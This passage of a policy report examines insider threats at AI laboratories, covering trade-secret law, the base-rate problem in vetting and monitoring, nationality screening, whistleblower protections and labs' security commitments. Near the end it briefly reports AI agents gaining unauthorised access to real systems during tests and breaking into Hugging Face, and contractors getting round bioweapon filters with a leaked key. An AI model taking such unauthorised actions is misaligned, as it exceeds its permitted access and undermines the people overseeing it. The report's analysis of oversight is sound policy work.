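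Some know-how is hard to protect because researchers carry it in memory. A researcher who has spent two years on training runs knows which settings work and which promising ideas failed. In a new job, she can avoid the failures without telling anyone why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that former employees may not realise that such knowledge is proprietary. Their example of a leak by a former employee is the Ding case, in which Ding took files. Leaks from memory are much harder to document because they leave no log.

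American law protects a trade secret in any form, so an engineer who memorises an unpublished training recipe and gives it to a competitor can be as liable as one who emails it. Ding was therefore wrong when he told a business partner that knowledge was no longer confidential after a person had left the job. But employees may use their general skill and experience at a new employer, including what they learned at the old company's expense. No clear line separates a secret recipe from an experienced researcher's sense of what to try next, so courts have to decide case by case.

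A company that suspects a leak also has to prove it. xAI's suit against Xuechen Li rests on an allegation that he copied files, and investigators can search a device for copied files. But if a competitor hires someone and then adopts a technique similar to one used by their former employer, it can say its own staff thought of it, and that may well be true.

The law limits a company's power to keep a former employee out of a new job. Under the 2016 US federal trade-secret law, a judge can order a former employee not to use a secret but can't block a new job merely because of what the person knows. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, refuses to enforce nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor. English courts enforce such agreements if they are reasonable.

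Delaying a departing employee's move to a rival would help because AI secrets lose their value quickly. If techniques kept improving at the pace of 2012 to 2023, a rival would make much of the same progress on its own during a one-year wait. A California lab can't impose that wait, but it can offer to pay people to stay away from rivals for a while.

Confidentiality agreements are easier to enforce. At ISL3, staff sign a separate one for each compartment, so an honest employee knows exactly what is secret. The agreements also help the company show in court that it took reasonable measures to protect the information. They can't forbid every disclosure, since American law protects employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected crime.

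None of this will deter someone who plans to leave the country. Ali Alzabarah, the engineer accused of spying on Twitter's users for Saudi Arabia, flew out of the United States the day after his managers confronted him. American courts can do little about a researcher who has settled in a country whose government wants the information, and the former employer may never find out what they passed on.

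## Can vetting and monitoring find an insider in time, and at what cost?

A laboratory can do little about a leak once the employee responsible has settled abroad. An insider-risk programme is meant to find such a person earlier, through vetting, monitoring, investigation and staff support. The main difficulty is that almost everyone it examines is innocent.

### From hiring to departure

At hiring, the laboratory confirms that applicants are who they claim to be and that their degrees and previous jobs are real. A video call no longer proves identity, since North Korean workers have passed interviews with stolen identities and deepfakes. The laboratory should meet each applicant in person and check their original documents at that meeting before it grants any access. Gekker and colleagues note that the background checks most technology companies buy cover only criminal records and past employment.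 These checks won't reveal that a candidate is deep in debt or in touch with a foreign intelligence service.

An employee's circumstances can also change after hiring. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told Mint that companies traditionally verify an employee's identity and then trust whatever they do. He has a product to sell, but the Twitter case supports him, because Saudi officials approached Ahmad Abouammo after he had started working there. Gekker and colleagues recommend repeating the checks at intervals and whenever someone's access to sensitive information changes significantly.

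Monitoring covers the time between vetting checks. Software records logins, file transfers and badge scans, and compares them with what the person or their colleagues usually do. It might raise an alert when an engineer downloads ten times the usual amount or opens files from a project she doesn't work on. An analyst then looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a new assignment. If the analyst finds none, security staff and lawyers open an investigation, preserve the records and limit the person's access.

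Investigators can move fast when they have a physical object to examine. Prosecutors say Abdulrahman Alfozan installed a recorder in an OpenAI conference room around 28 September 2026. The company found it two days later and used its own AI models to analyse the hardware and trace its origin, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. Early forensic reviews found no evidence that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. A member of the Saudi royal family often communicated with Alfozan and wanted to hire him for an AI startup in Saudi Arabia, according to the Reuters investigation that NDTV republished. If that contact began after he joined OpenAI in July 2025, no check at hiring could have found it.

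Staff support gets less attention than surveillance, but it addresses the causes of a leak. Carnegie Mellon University (2022) considers employees' goodwill essential to keeping the risk from deliberate insiders low. An engineer with gambling debts, or with parents whom a foreign government has threatened, needs someone to tell. If she expects to lose her job for speaking up, she will probably keep quiet, and the recruiter will be the only person offering help. A laboratory can offer confidential advice, a loan or a lawyer, and can move her to less sensitive work on the same pay until the problem passes.

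### When and how insiders steal

The best-known collection of cases comes from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) analysed 48 cases from American courts. In 56%, the insider stole something within a month of resigning. In 79%, the insider took material from their own area of work, and in 44% they had signed an agreement that the employer owned the material.

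Moore and colleagues divided the 48 cases into two types. The 27 "entitled independents" mostly acted alone and took work they regarded as their own to a new job or a side business. They planned little, and fewer than a quarter tried to deceive their employer. The other 21 involved an "ambitious leader" who recruited insiders for a larger plan, such as founding a competitor. These thefts took more preparation, because in just over half of them the main insider had permission to see only part of what the group wanted. One woman transferred documents to a foreign company for almost two years. A few weeks before she left the country, she asked her supervisor for a project that would give her access to more.

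All twelve thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company were of the ambitious-leader type. This is mildly encouraging for defenders because recruiting colleagues and asking for extra access leave traces. Moore and colleagues found at least one warning sign in every ambitious-leader case. But they were looking back at people already known to be guilty, and many honest employees also ask for interesting projects.

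Collins, Spooner and colleagues (2013), in *Spotlight On*, looked only at thefts from American organisations for foreign beneficiaries. They found 29 in CERT's database, and 21 of the insiders were scientists or engineers. Where the method was known, nobody had used malicious software or exploited a technical flaw. Most planned the theft in advance, and 27 tried to hide it, for example by deleting files or lying in an exit interview. In six cases a foreign organisation made the first approach and supplied money or technical help, and in eleven the insider made the offer.

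Some familiar warning signs look weak. The FBI's *Insider Threat Brochure* lists disgruntlement, odd working hours, unexplained wealth and unreported foreign travel. But Moore and colleagues found signs of dissatisfaction in only 10% of the ambitious-leader cases. Collins and colleagues knew the time of the theft in 20 foreign-beneficiary cases, and 14 of those thefts took place entirely during working hours.

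Searching logs from the month before departure looks more promising. Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013), in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, asked how far back an employer should search the logs of someone who is leaving. They fitted a curve to the number of days between each insider's last known theft and their departure. On that curve, the share of last thefts in the final *w* days is 1 − (1 − 0.0205)ʷ, which is 46% for 30 days, 71% for 60 and 84% for 90. Each extra month of logs therefore covers fewer last thefts than the one before.

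The study's estimate that a two-month review could catch about 70% of these thieves is too optimistic. Only 26 of the 93 thefts in the database had usable dates, and the curve fitted even those poorly. The estimate also covers only whether a theft happened during the two months and doesn't account for whether a reviewer would recognise the theft, which the study left for later research. Every insider in the sample had left their employer, but a spy whom a foreign state wants to keep in place never triggers a departure review. A 60-day search would also have missed Linwei Ding's main uploads, because he finished them almost eight months before he resigned from Google.

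CERT's cases are old and include only people who were caught and prosecuted. Moore and colleagues warned in 2011 against generalising from them with confidence. In one of the 29 foreign cases, a company paid a senior engineer more than $150,000 over more than five years for his employer's secrets. The employer found out only when it interviewed a job applicant who had worked for the company that paid him. Without that interview, the case might never have entered the database.

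Still, a departure review costs little and affects people who have already decided to leave. A laboratory could keep a year of logs and search all of them when a researcher with access to sensitive work resigns. Storing the logs is inexpensive compared with the value of the secrets, and a longer search would also find thieves like Ding who stop copying files well before they resign.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

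Searching for a spy among people who aren't leaving is much harder. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why with an imaginary group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, who all take a polygraph test. The test records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions. The examiner can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to fail fewer innocent people.

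| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per spy caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | 20 |

The example assumes a better test than the research supports. Its accuracy index is 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen spy would look more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent employee nine times out of ten. Even so, most of the people who fail the test are innocent, because innocent employees far outnumber spies. At the sensitive setting, the test catches 80% of the 10 spies, or 8 people, but also wrongly fails 16% of the 9,990 innocent employees, or about 1,600 people.

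The same arithmetic applies to any detector, including software that looks for unusual behaviour. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of employees who are spies. Let *s* be the share of spies the detector flags, and *f* the share of innocent people it flags. The share of flagged people who are really spies is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and the sensitive polygraph flags 80% of spies and 16% of innocent employees, about one flagged person in 200 is a spy. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the test could flag only one innocent employee in 1,250 while still flagging 80% of spies.

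Screening is no easier at an AI laboratory, even though it is smaller. At a company of 5,000 where one employee in 2,200 is a spy (the rate behind the earlier 90% estimate), the sensitive test would flag about 800 innocent people and, on average, fewer than two spies. Monitoring software has even more chances to be wrong because it judges individual events. At Google's rate of about six million uploads and downloads a day, a rule that misjudged one event in a million would produce about six false alarms daily.

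One way to improve these odds is to examine fewer people, the ones a state would target. Suppose 50 employees work directly with the weights and a state has targeted this group, so that one of them is a spy. The same test would flag about eight innocent people, and a flagged person would have roughly a one in eleven chance of being the spy. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, made a similar change. It cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

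The other is a better follow-up test. Doctors can use an imperfect screening test because a more accurate one follows it. The National Research Council found that polygraph screening has no such second test, and recommended using a failed result only as a reason to investigate, never to punish. Investigators can check an alert about a file transfer by opening the file, but they have nothing comparable to check when the alert is about someone's mood or working hours.

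Combining several weak tests could help too. If two tests each caught 80% of spies and wrongly flagged 16% of innocent people, and their errors were independent, 6.4 of the 10 spies and about 256 innocent people would fail both. That is a large improvement, but the errors may well be correlated, since an anxious person might fail a polygraph and also behave oddly at work. The National Research Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine methods but found no serious research on doing so.

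A polygraph can have effects that don't depend on its accuracy. Some people confess because they believe the machine works, and others don't apply for jobs that require the test. But managers who believe in it too may relax other precautions. Ana Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, after years of spying for Cuba. The National Research Council also warned that trained spies might learn to beat the test, and that agencies lose skilled people to false suspicion.

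Vetting and monitoring can find some insiders in time, mainly those who are clumsy, about to leave, or moving files in bulk. Software has almost nothing to detect when a patient spy reads only what her job lets her read and remembers it. To guard against her, the laboratory has to rely on limiting what any one person can see.

### Government clearances for laboratory staff

A private company is limited in what it can ask about an applicant's life. Gekker and colleagues propose that the American government help by adapting the security clearances it requires for secret work. Applicants for a clearance report their finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and psychiatric treatment, and investigators check the answers. Some applicants also take a polygraph. Lying on the forms can be a crime, whereas someone who lies to an ordinary employer usually risks only losing the job.

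Clearances would also let intelligence agencies share classified warnings with laboratories. An agency may know which recruiter is interested in a laboratory but be unable to tell anyone there who isn't cleared. Cleared security staff could receive that warning and look for contacts between the recruiter and their colleagues.

Gekker and colleagues describe two forms of government vetting. The government could give formal clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or it could carry out narrower investigations, for instance into links with foreign intelligence services, without granting a clearance. The experts they consulted ranked government vetting tenth for cost-effectiveness and left it out of their ten most important priorities. Only 14 people scored the importance of the proposals, so the exact rank means little, but the experts evidently saw vetting as useful rather than decisive.

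One objection to requiring clearances is that they can take many months, and a laboratory that waited that long would lose candidates to rivals that didn't. Another is that the United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, which would exclude much of the current research staff from the most sensitive projects. Gekker and colleagues themselves acknowledge that overly strict rules can slow research and make a laboratory less attractive to the best people.

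Clearances would also give the government power over individual researchers. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission took away Robert Oppenheimer's clearance, after he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The government didn't annul that decision until 2022. A researcher who criticised official AI policy might worry about losing her clearance at the next review, which could shut her out of her whole line of work, not just one job.

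Clearances don't stop every spy. Robert Hanssen and Ana Montes both had them, and Britain cleared Klaus Fuchs for secret work. These failures show why a clearance shouldn't replace controls on copying. They don't prove that clearances are useless, because nobody can count the spies who failed the checks or never applied.

The narrower version seems the better choice for now. The 20 people who can copy the weights, or the 50 who work directly with them, are few enough for investigators to examine each carefully, and they are the people a state would most want to recruit. Extending this to every engineer would cost far more and, because insiders are rare, would mostly cast suspicion on innocent staff.

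### Screening by nationality

Some officials would rather look at where people come from. Mint reports that a number of Trump administration officials regard the employment of Chinese nationals by AI companies as a security weakness. The argument isn't baseless. China's government seeks American AI technology, and it can threaten relatives who live in China. In CERT's data, 22 of the 29 insiders who stole for a foreign beneficiary helped one in their country of birth. (The same study's breakdown of these cases adds up to 21.)

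However, that figure describes people who stole, whereas an employer needs to know how many people born in a given country will steal. Suppose a fifth of a laboratory's staff were born in a country of concern, and three quarters of its spies came from that group, about the proportion in CERT's cases. Treating the whole group as suspects would flag 75% of the spies and about 20% of the innocent staff. The sensitive polygraph did better, flagging 80% of spies and 16% of innocent people, and the National Research Council considered even that unacceptable.

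The assumption also favours this kind of screening. Court cases cover only people whom investigators chose to investigate, so if agents look harder at one group, that group will be over-represented. A state that knew laboratories no longer hired its citizens would also approach someone else. Saudi Arabia, for example, recruited Abouammo, an American. Among the eleven insiders in CERT's data who offered their services to a foreign organisation, only five helped one in their country of birth.

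American laboratories would also find it very hard to replace foreign-born researchers. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had earned their undergraduate degrees in China and 37% in the United States. An exclusion rule would send many of these people to competitors, possibly in China.

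Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked for the American military during the Second World War. In 1950 the US government withdrew his clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country for five years. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile programme.

A more recent attempt was the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department started in November 2018 to fight economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors increasingly used it against university scientists who had failed to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations, often without alleging theft. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges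 under the Economic Espionage Act.

Several prosecutions under the US Justice Department's China Initiative collapsed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest. The initiative also covered real thefts, such as Xiaorong You's theft of coating formulas from Coca-Cola, but the department could have prosecuted her without a programme named after a country. It ended the initiative in February 2022 and acknowledged that grouping the cases under that name had created a perception of bias.

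The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% didn't feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. But 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology. An association of Asian American scholars helped run the survey, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true percentages could be lower. University professors also face different rules from employees of AI companies.

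Publication records support the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues found that 900 scientists of Chinese descent moved from an American institution to one abroad in 2010, and 2,621 did in 2021. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets probably account for part of the increase, but the initiative plainly frightened many more people than it convicted.

This kind of fear also harms security directly. William Sebold was able to become a double agent for the FBI only because he reported the German officers who had pressed him to spy. A Chinese-born engineer whose parents receive a threatening visit could be just as valuable to investigators, but she won't come forward if she expects the company to treat her as a suspect.

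A laboratory can assess risk directly rather than judge it by nationality. It can ask all staff in the most sensitive roles whether a foreign government has a hold over them, through relatives, debts, property or a past job, and offer help to those who say yes. American law also supports this approach, since it generally forbids employers to reject people because of their national origin. It exempts jobs that legally require a government clearance, however, so a broad clearance programme could bring back the exclusion that the law otherwise prevents.

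### When a whistleblower looks like a spy

A spy and an employee who plans to report a danger may both read files outside their own projects, save copies, contact outsiders privately and feel angry at their managers. Monitoring software records these actions but not the motive behind them. If a laboratory had two spies and 20 people gathering evidence of a safety problem, a system that flagged both groups at the same rate would flag ten whistleblowers for each spy.

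A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell whether a company dismissed staff for mishandling information or for raising safety concerns. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR, the non-profit that investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face that July. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers told him orally he was dismissed over how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He believes he was really dismissed for raising concerns about OpenAI losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

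Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The three also denied being the source of a press article about OpenAI's new model designs. They said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives in their dealings with outside groups, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

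OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust going beyond what the letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI didn't publish the details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company may have had good grounds for the firings that it couldn't disclose without revealing more secrets. But colleagues who don't know what the three researchers did wrong can't know which conversations are still safe, so the cautious response is to stop talking to outside evaluators altogether.

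Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported.

A laboratory that frightens employees out of reporting lax security loses its easiest way to learn where a spy could get in. Much of what the public knows about OpenAI's lax controls comes from employees who complained about them, first to managers and later to reporters.

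### What the law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, has the most specific American whistleblower rules for AI developers. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk by scale, for example a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also protects employees who report that the developer has broken the Act.

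The employee may report to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform their directors at least quarterly. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

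The Act leaves large gaps. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem in another team's code may have no protection under it. An outside evaluator such as METR isn't on the list of recipients. The Act also doesn't cover dangers below its high threshold.

Federal law partly fills the gap by protecting employees who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official. But it protects only reports of suspected legal violations, and a laboratory can do something dangerous without breaking the law.

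Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect people who report a substantial danger, even one that breaks no law, or a security failure that could let a foreign entity acquire AI technology, including by theft. Under such a law, an employee who told a regulator that her company's code was open to everyone would be a protected whistleblower rather than a suspected leaker. The European Union's general whistleblower directive was due to cover breaches of the EU AI Act from August 2026.

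### Reporting a danger without leaking a secret

Intelligence agencies have dealt with this conflict for decades. An American intelligence officer can take an urgent complaint to an inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, and through that office to the intelligence committees of Congress. The people who hear the complaint are cleared, so the officer can explain the problem fully without exposing secrets to a foreign state. Retaliation still happens, and the system depends on the inspector general's independence, but it gives officers an alternative to leaking.

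AI employees have asked for something similar. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They accepted that staff should protect trade secrets when raising concerns, and claimed a right to go public only where no adequate process existed.

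Laboratories can apply some of their own security methods to the monitoring team. An investigator could need approval from someone outside the security department to open an employee's messages, a rule known as two-person authorisation. The monitoring software could also show analysts a code number instead of a name until they had documented a reason for suspicion. These rules would make it harder for a manager to use the system against a critic, and the record of approvals would help an honest investigator defend their decision.

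Clear written permission would prevent some disputes. A researcher who works with an outside evaluator should know in advance what she may discuss, with whom, and whom to ask when unsure. The evaluator could also work inside the laboratory, on its machines, so that sensitive documents never have to leave. If the laboratory still dismisses someone for mishandling information, it could give the reasons in writing and let a cleared outsider review the evidence.

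Secrets could leak through a protected reporting channel. Limiting the length of reports would protect the weights but not a training recipe. Protecting know-how therefore depends on who receives the reports, so the laboratory and the government would have to vet the recipients as carefully as the employees who write to them.

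## What have laboratories promised and governments required?

Laboratories mostly decide for themselves which protections against insiders to adopt. The leading ones publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and the precautions they will take if they find any. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes its original promises as "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model could help someone make biological weapons, the company had to strengthen its defences against misuse and theft. How much protection such a promise offers depends on which thieves the company plans to stop.

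### Which insiders did Anthropic's ASL-3 standard cover?

Anthropic first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. That month's version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set the goal of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covered attackers including criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, "internal employees" and state hackers who attack widely without singling out a target. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, including by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

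A footnote then removed most of the dangerous employees from the list. The standard covered only "basic" insider risk, from people who had no access, even temporarily, to the systems that process model weights. Insiders who had such access, or could request it, counted as "sophisticated" and were out of scope. Even an engineer with no training in espionage was a sophisticated insider if her job let her request temporary access to one of those systems. The footnote also excluded anyone compromised by a state.

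| The employee's access to systems that process weights | Not compromised by a state | Compromised by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Has none and can't request it | Covered | Excluded |
| Has it or can request it | Excluded | Excluded |

So the standard covered the employees least able to take the weights. RAND's SL3 has a similar name but is meant to stop dishonest employees in general.

The exclusion used to be narrower. Anthropic (2026) notes in its version history that before 14 May 2025 the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The company called the new footnote a minor revision. Eight days later it announced that ASL-3 was in force. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic couldn't have met the older wording by then.

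Anthropic said it left out the state programmes because tests should confirm that the model wouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That makes sense for a government with its own weapons laboratories, but less so for an insider acting alone, who could sell the weights to a group that has none. In its February 2026 Risk Report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, the company explained more candidly that stopping sophisticated insiders requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

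Anthropic still restricted access to the weights for the people excluded from the promise, whom its policy calls sophisticated. Its report on the new safeguards described a system for anyone who needs that access. The employee has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. The company said it had added more than 100 controls, including a preliminary egress limit, and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related matters, within the 5% to 10% its policy had expected. It was still working to reduce exceptions to its controls and ways of bypassing them.

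ASL-3 applied only to weights. Anthropic protects its code and know-how under a broader security programme, but the standard set no comparable goal for that programme. Linwei Ding took no weights from Google, so a theft like his at Anthropic wouldn't have breached ASL-3.

Outsiders have argued about whether the company met even this standard. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose staff might be able to reach the weights. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the promise to stop corporate espionage teams should cover such people. Anthropic's side replied that the May footnote had excluded this threat. That reading requires "insider" to include a supplier's employees. They are insiders in the broad sense that matters for security, but the policy's term is "internal employees",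 which fits the critic's reading better. Neither reading shows how well the cloud companies guard the weights.

### How the 2026 policy changed the promise

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The strongest protection against insiders is in the industry recommendations.

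The recommendation applies once AI can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. Under it, a developer should then make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also show that theft of the weights wouldn't make a catastrophe much more likely, even if the thief had a leading state's support. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

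This is far more demanding than ASL-3, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The 2025 policy required at least an "ASL-4" security standard, meant to prevent theft by states, for any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, so protection against states has gone from a requirement to a recommendation.

Anthropic's reason is that the risk to the world depends on every developer. If one company stopped work to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a better argument against pausing alone than against promising strong security. Pausing alone lets rivals get ahead, but guarding weights keeps them from rivals and foreign states even if no other company does the same. Strict security also slows research, though, so it too can make a company fall behind.

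Anthropic retained two conditional promises to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such arguments, it will match or exceed their protections, even if that means waiting. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Rivals keep the details of their security secret, partly for good reasons, so the second promise may never take effect.

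In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument, but "They decide what is a good argument." An April update clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. This doesn't answer his objection, which is about what Anthropic must do.

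Anthropic's plans are more concrete. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as of 19 October 2026, sets a target of reaching an "eyes on everything" state by 1 January 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). The company would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, human or AI. By 1 July 2027 it wants to complete a strong majority of a list of improvements to protect its weights and training. The list isn't public. In October the company added goals for the physical security of its data centres, because it is building more of its own.

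Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. A state would want such a model more than any earlier one, but Anthropic's target for the main hardening work is several months later.

### What OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise

OpenAI also covers insiders in its Preparedness Framework, where it says safeguards need to withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external", as quoted by Delaney and colleagues. This is broader than Anthropic's footnote, but OpenAI doesn't specify how well-supported an insider it expects to stop.

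Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels directly, which has the advantage that outsiders can look up what each level requires. It recommends protection at about SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. SL2 isn't meant to stop insiders, so a model could be dangerous enough to need special protection under the framework and still not call for defences against a dishonest employee.

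Meta and xAI promised less in their 2025 frameworks. Meta said it would give only a small number of experts access to its most dangerous models, and would prevent theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. "Commercially practicable" lets the company reject a defence it considers too expensive. xAI said its security was sufficient to stop motivated non-state attackers. Neither that promise nor ASL-3 would cover an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

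### What the law says about insiders

Two American states and the European Union have rules on securing model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties, and must cover catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has substantially identical text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

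Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard. A company has to write a plan and comply with it, but the plan can be weak. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague. If a company promises two-person approval for every copy, it breaks the law when somebody skips the approval, but it probably wouldn't if it had promised only "appropriate access controls".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific. Companies that sign it commit to "protect against insider threats", and its listed measures include training in how to recognise and report such threats, and background checks on people who could access the weights. Signatories must also describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. The Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which requires adequate cybersecurity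 for the most capable models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

| Rule | What it requires about insiders | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published description of how the company protects unreleased weights from internal and external parties | The attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
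| New York's RAISE Act | Substantially the same | The attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator |
| EU Code of Practice | Protection against insider threats, with specific measures | The AI Office, which can fine companies under the AI Act |

None of these bodies routinely tests whether an employee could steal a model. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published plan or making misleading claims about it, but first has to learn of the problem. The AI Office gets more information, but most of it is the company's own description. Such a description isn't hard to write, since METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers developers a sample, drawn mainly from the Code, with gaps to fill in.

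California's incident-reporting rules also have a gap for espionage. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service that copied a model and used it for research would hurt nobody in the short run, so the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to tell California. The EU Code treats the exfiltration of weights as a serious incident in itself and requires a first report within five days.

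Anthropic has proposed rules for governments to adopt that would close the gap. Its *Advanced AI Framework* of June 2026 would count any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident (Anthropic, 2026). The definition leaves out code and know-how, though these are what insiders are best documented as taking.

### What companies changed in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI moved staff to security work in 2026. The year's most public incidents involved AI agents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. These weren't insider leaks, but some remedies also restrict human insiders.

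Anthropic had begun its effort before those incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the security team started a company-wide programme in early April because the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Claude Mythos Preview had become a model that well-resourced attackers might want to steal. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

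Two of the changes bear directly on theft by employees. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to justify each connection. RAND recommends both kinds of control. Anthropic hasn't published how many people still have standing access.

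Suppliers were a weak point in the same months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used the models outside their assigned work. The key worked for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, much as Google learned of Ding's presentation in Beijing. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic deserves credit for containing the problem within 90 minutes, but its own monitoring should have caught the misuse.

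*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that monitoring of past AI use still didn't cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters that summer. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced AI agents. It now plans to run some models in isolated environments, though in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

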